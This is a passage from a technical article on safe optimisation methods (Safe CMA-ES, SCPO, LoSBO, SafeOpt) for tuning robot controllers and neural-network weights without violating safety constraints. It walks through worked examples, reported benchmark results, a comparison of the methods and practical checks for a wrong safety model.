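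1. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the trials of the last five generations and takes the steepest slope that it finds in the prediction as L. It measures distance in standard deviations of the current search distribution.
2. It surrounds each recent safe solution with a ball whose radius is the solution's safety margin divided by L. Together, the balls form the safe region.
3. It draws the offspring. If one falls outside the region, the algorithm moves it in a straight line towards a nearby safe solution until it reaches the edge of that solution's ball.
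4. It evaluates the adjusted offspring and updates the search distribution with them.
5. If any offspring violated a constraint, it raises L. The factor is 10 if all of them did and about 3.2 if half did. After generations without violations, this correction gradually disappears.

In the feedback loop with σ_w = 0.2, the safety score changes by at most 0.2 per standard deviation, so the parent's margin of 0.5 gives a ball with a radius of 2.5 standard deviations. A draw of k = −0.1 lies 3.5 standard deviations away, and the algorithm would move it to k = 0.1, the edge of stability. If the estimated slope L is 20% too low, the radius becomes 3.1 and the offspring ends up at k = −0.025, where the loop is unstable. Because the algorithm moves offspring to the edge of the ball, any underestimate of L can make them unstable.

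Uchida and colleagues tested the algorithm on four standard mathematical functions with 5 and 20 variables, repeating each test 50 times. In the first set of tests, half of the search space was unsafe and each run had 1,000 evaluations. With 5 variables, more than 75% of runs had no unsafe evaluation. With 20 variables, two of the functions had unsafe evaluations in the first few generations, probably because the model had too little data, but none after that.

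In the second set, one variable had to stay on one side of a boundary, and each run had 10,000 evaluations per variable. The median number of unsafe evaluations was zero for every function, while the comparison methods kept making them. But the safe version improved more slowly throughout the run on most functions, and on the hardest one with 20 variables it needed almost twice as many evaluations.

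These results are promising for an operator who can tolerate a few failures, but they don't support a strict safety claim. A median of zero means only that at least half of the runs had no violation, and "more than 75%" allows for a violation in almost a quarter of runs. Uchida and colleagues distinguish medical uses, which usually allow no unsafe trial, from robotics, where the number of spare robots might set the limit on unsafe trials.

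Safe CMA-ES was tested only on artificial problems, and it assumes that safety scores contain no measurement error. It also assumes that a slope limit exists, which is false if the score jumps when a robot falls. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) reports that the performance of a related algorithm dropped by two orders of magnitude on one function with no valid slope limit, because the algorithm's estimate of the limit was inaccurate. That test did not measure safety, but a similar error in safe CMA-ES would put the safe region in the wrong place.

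The method is impractical for large networks for a different reason. At its standard settings, CMA-ES would use 37 offspring per generation for the 76,000-weight network considered for the robot neck. After five generations, the Gaussian process would have 185 trials from which to estimate slopes in 76,000 directions. Unless the score depends on only a few of those directions, most of the ones in which it could fall steeply would remain unexplored.

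A follow-up, *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (May 2026), applies the idea to on/off settings, which safe CMA-ES can't handle. It suppressed unsafe evaluations better than the methods it was compared with, again on benchmark functions. The method could help an engineer choose which parts of a controller to switch on, but it doesn't make safe CMA-ES any more suitable for continuous network weights.

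### SCPO and the risk of checking

SCPO, which Cao and colleagues published in December 2025, is designed for neural networks. Learning starts from a safe backup controller plus a network that at first adds nothing. SCPO then checks each proposed change to the network's weights on a set of test episodes, which should include the most dangerous situations.

Let c(θ) be the amount by which a policy with weights θ exceeds a limit in a test episode, so a safe policy has c(θ) ≤ 0. SCPO computes an ordinary learning update, runs test episodes with the updated weights and stores the results alongside those of other recent updates. It then looks for the combination of stored updates that is closest to the new update but still appears safe.

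Because the true slope of c is unknown, SCPO estimates it from the stored results. It also uses a curvature limit M, which means that a step of length D can raise c by at most MD²/2 more than a straight line would predict.

For example, suppose c is −0.3 at the current weights and the proposed update has a length of 0.4. A test with the full update gives c = +0.1, which is unsafe. With M = 0.5, SCPO may take a fraction s of the step if

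−0.3 + 0.4s + 0.04(s + s²) ≤ 0.

The term 0.4s follows the straight line between the two measurements. The last term allows for curvature in both the measured step and the new one. The largest allowed value is s = 0.64, so SCPO shortens the step from 0.4 to 0.26. It then reruns the test episodes with the shortened step. If a violation occurs, it increases M and tries a smaller step. It accepts the new weights only after the test episodes show no violation.

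The size of this calculation depends on the number of stored updates and limits, not on the number of weights, so SCPO can handle a neural network. If the curvature limit is right, every accepted policy satisfies the limits in the test episodes, but this guarantee doesn't extend to situations outside the test set.

Cao and colleagues ran two small computer experiments. In the first, a network had to copy a wavy curve while keeping its output within ±1.4, although parts of the curve went further. The team checked the limit at 64 points. The output followed the curve within the limit and flattened out where the curve went beyond it, without violations. A version that replaced the hard check with a penalty didn't stay strictly within the limit.

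In the second experiment, the policy pushed a simulated mass along a line and had to bring it to rest at a target. The training signal came from a deliberately bad expert whose aggressive, noisy actions failed from many starting states. The policy came to act more like the expert but could still bring the mass to rest from the states the backup controller could handle. This shows that the check can block harmful updates in a simple system, though neither experiment involved a physical machine.

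On a physical machine, SCPO's safety check can itself cause an accident, because it involves running the candidate policy. In the example above, the full update had to be run to show that it was unsafe, and each candidate rejected after that could also cause an accident. The guarantee covers the policies that SCPO accepts, but testing a policy that it rejects can still damage the robot. SCPO therefore belongs in a simulator, or behind a safeguard that works independently of the weights.

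An operator could also test a shorter step first. If c can rise by at most 1.5 per unit of weight change and is currently −0.3, the first step can have length 0.2. This adds LoSBO's slope limit to SCPO, so it shares LoSBO's drawback that the limit must be known in advance.

The offspring in an ES already provide many weight changes with measured safety scores. SCPO's calculation could use these to shorten a dangerous update to the parent, with only a few extra trials, but the offspring themselves would still have run without protection.

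### How the methods compare

| Method | Weights in the reported tests | What the operator must supply | Violations during trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 2 on the quadrotor | A safe start, model settings and B | None with probability 1 − δ if B is valid, but no proven limit with β = 2 |
| LoSBO | Few, or moderately many with LoS-GP-UCB | A safe start, a slope limit and an error limit | None if both limits are correct |
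| Safe CMA-ES | 5 and 20 | Several safe starts, but no slope limit | Some possible, mostly early in the run |
| SCPO | A neural network | A backup controller and test episodes | Possible in every candidate that it tests |

The methods that handle more weights need less prior knowledge, but they rely on estimates, and an error in those estimates may go unnoticed until the system violates a safety constraint. LoSBO is the best of these methods for tuning a few gains on an irreplaceable machine, provided that the operator can justify the slope limit. Safe CMA-ES is a better choice for tuning five to twenty parameters on a machine that can withstand a few failures. The GoSafe algorithm described earlier adds a backup controller to SafeOpt, which also protects against some errors in the safety model.

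### Signs that the safety model is wrong

The operator should save the predicted safety score and its lower limit before each trial, then compare them with the result, because this often reveals a wrong model before anything breaks. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.4 with a lower limit of 0.3, and the trial gives 0.1. The trial was safe, but the model's error is serious, and the next trial at the edge of the safe set could violate the safety constraint.

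If the model is right and the limit is two standard deviations below the prediction, with measurement error included in the standard deviation, about 2.3% of results should fall below the limit by chance. Three or more such results in 30 trials would occur only about 3% of the time. An operator with an expensive machine should stop and investigate after the first result below the limit.

A slope limit is easier to test. For any two trials, the operator subtracts 2E from the difference between their scores and divides by the distance between their weights. If the result is greater than L, at least one of the supplied limits is wrong. In the feedback loop, L = 0.5 would have allowed the operator to jump from k = 0.6 to k = −0.3. A trial at k = 0.35 would typically have given a score of 0.25 and a slope of at least 0.6, which would have refuted the limit without harm. A few moderate moves are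 therefore worthwhile before using the full range that the model allows, although they can't prove that L is large enough, because the score may fall more steeply somewhere else.

The model's settings should stay fixed during the search, unless the operator makes them more cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose theirs beforehand because fitting them to the data as the search proceeds can give confidence limits that miss the true function. For example, a few smooth results near the start could produce a long length scale, which could then lead to a large jump.

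The machine can also change between trials. Repeating the starting weights about every ten trials would reveal this, since their score should stay the same apart from measurement error. If the score falls, a drained battery, a different load or a worn part may have made the older trials unreliable, and the operator should shrink the safe set until new trials support it.

The corrections that safe CMA-ES and SCPO make during a run can also be a sign that their safety estimates are too optimistic. Safe CMA-ES re-estimates the slope every generation, but it applies its extra correction factor only after a violation, so on hardware this warning comes late. SCPO raises its curvature limit when a candidate fails a test, and frequent increases in a simulator suggest that its estimates are too optimistic for the real machine.

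None of these checks can detect a danger that the safety score leaves out. The quadrotor's performance score could have matched every prediction before the crash. The operator should also log quantities that are not part of any score, such as rotation speed, motor current and temperature, and stop expanding the safe set if one of them moves well outside the range seen with the starting weights.
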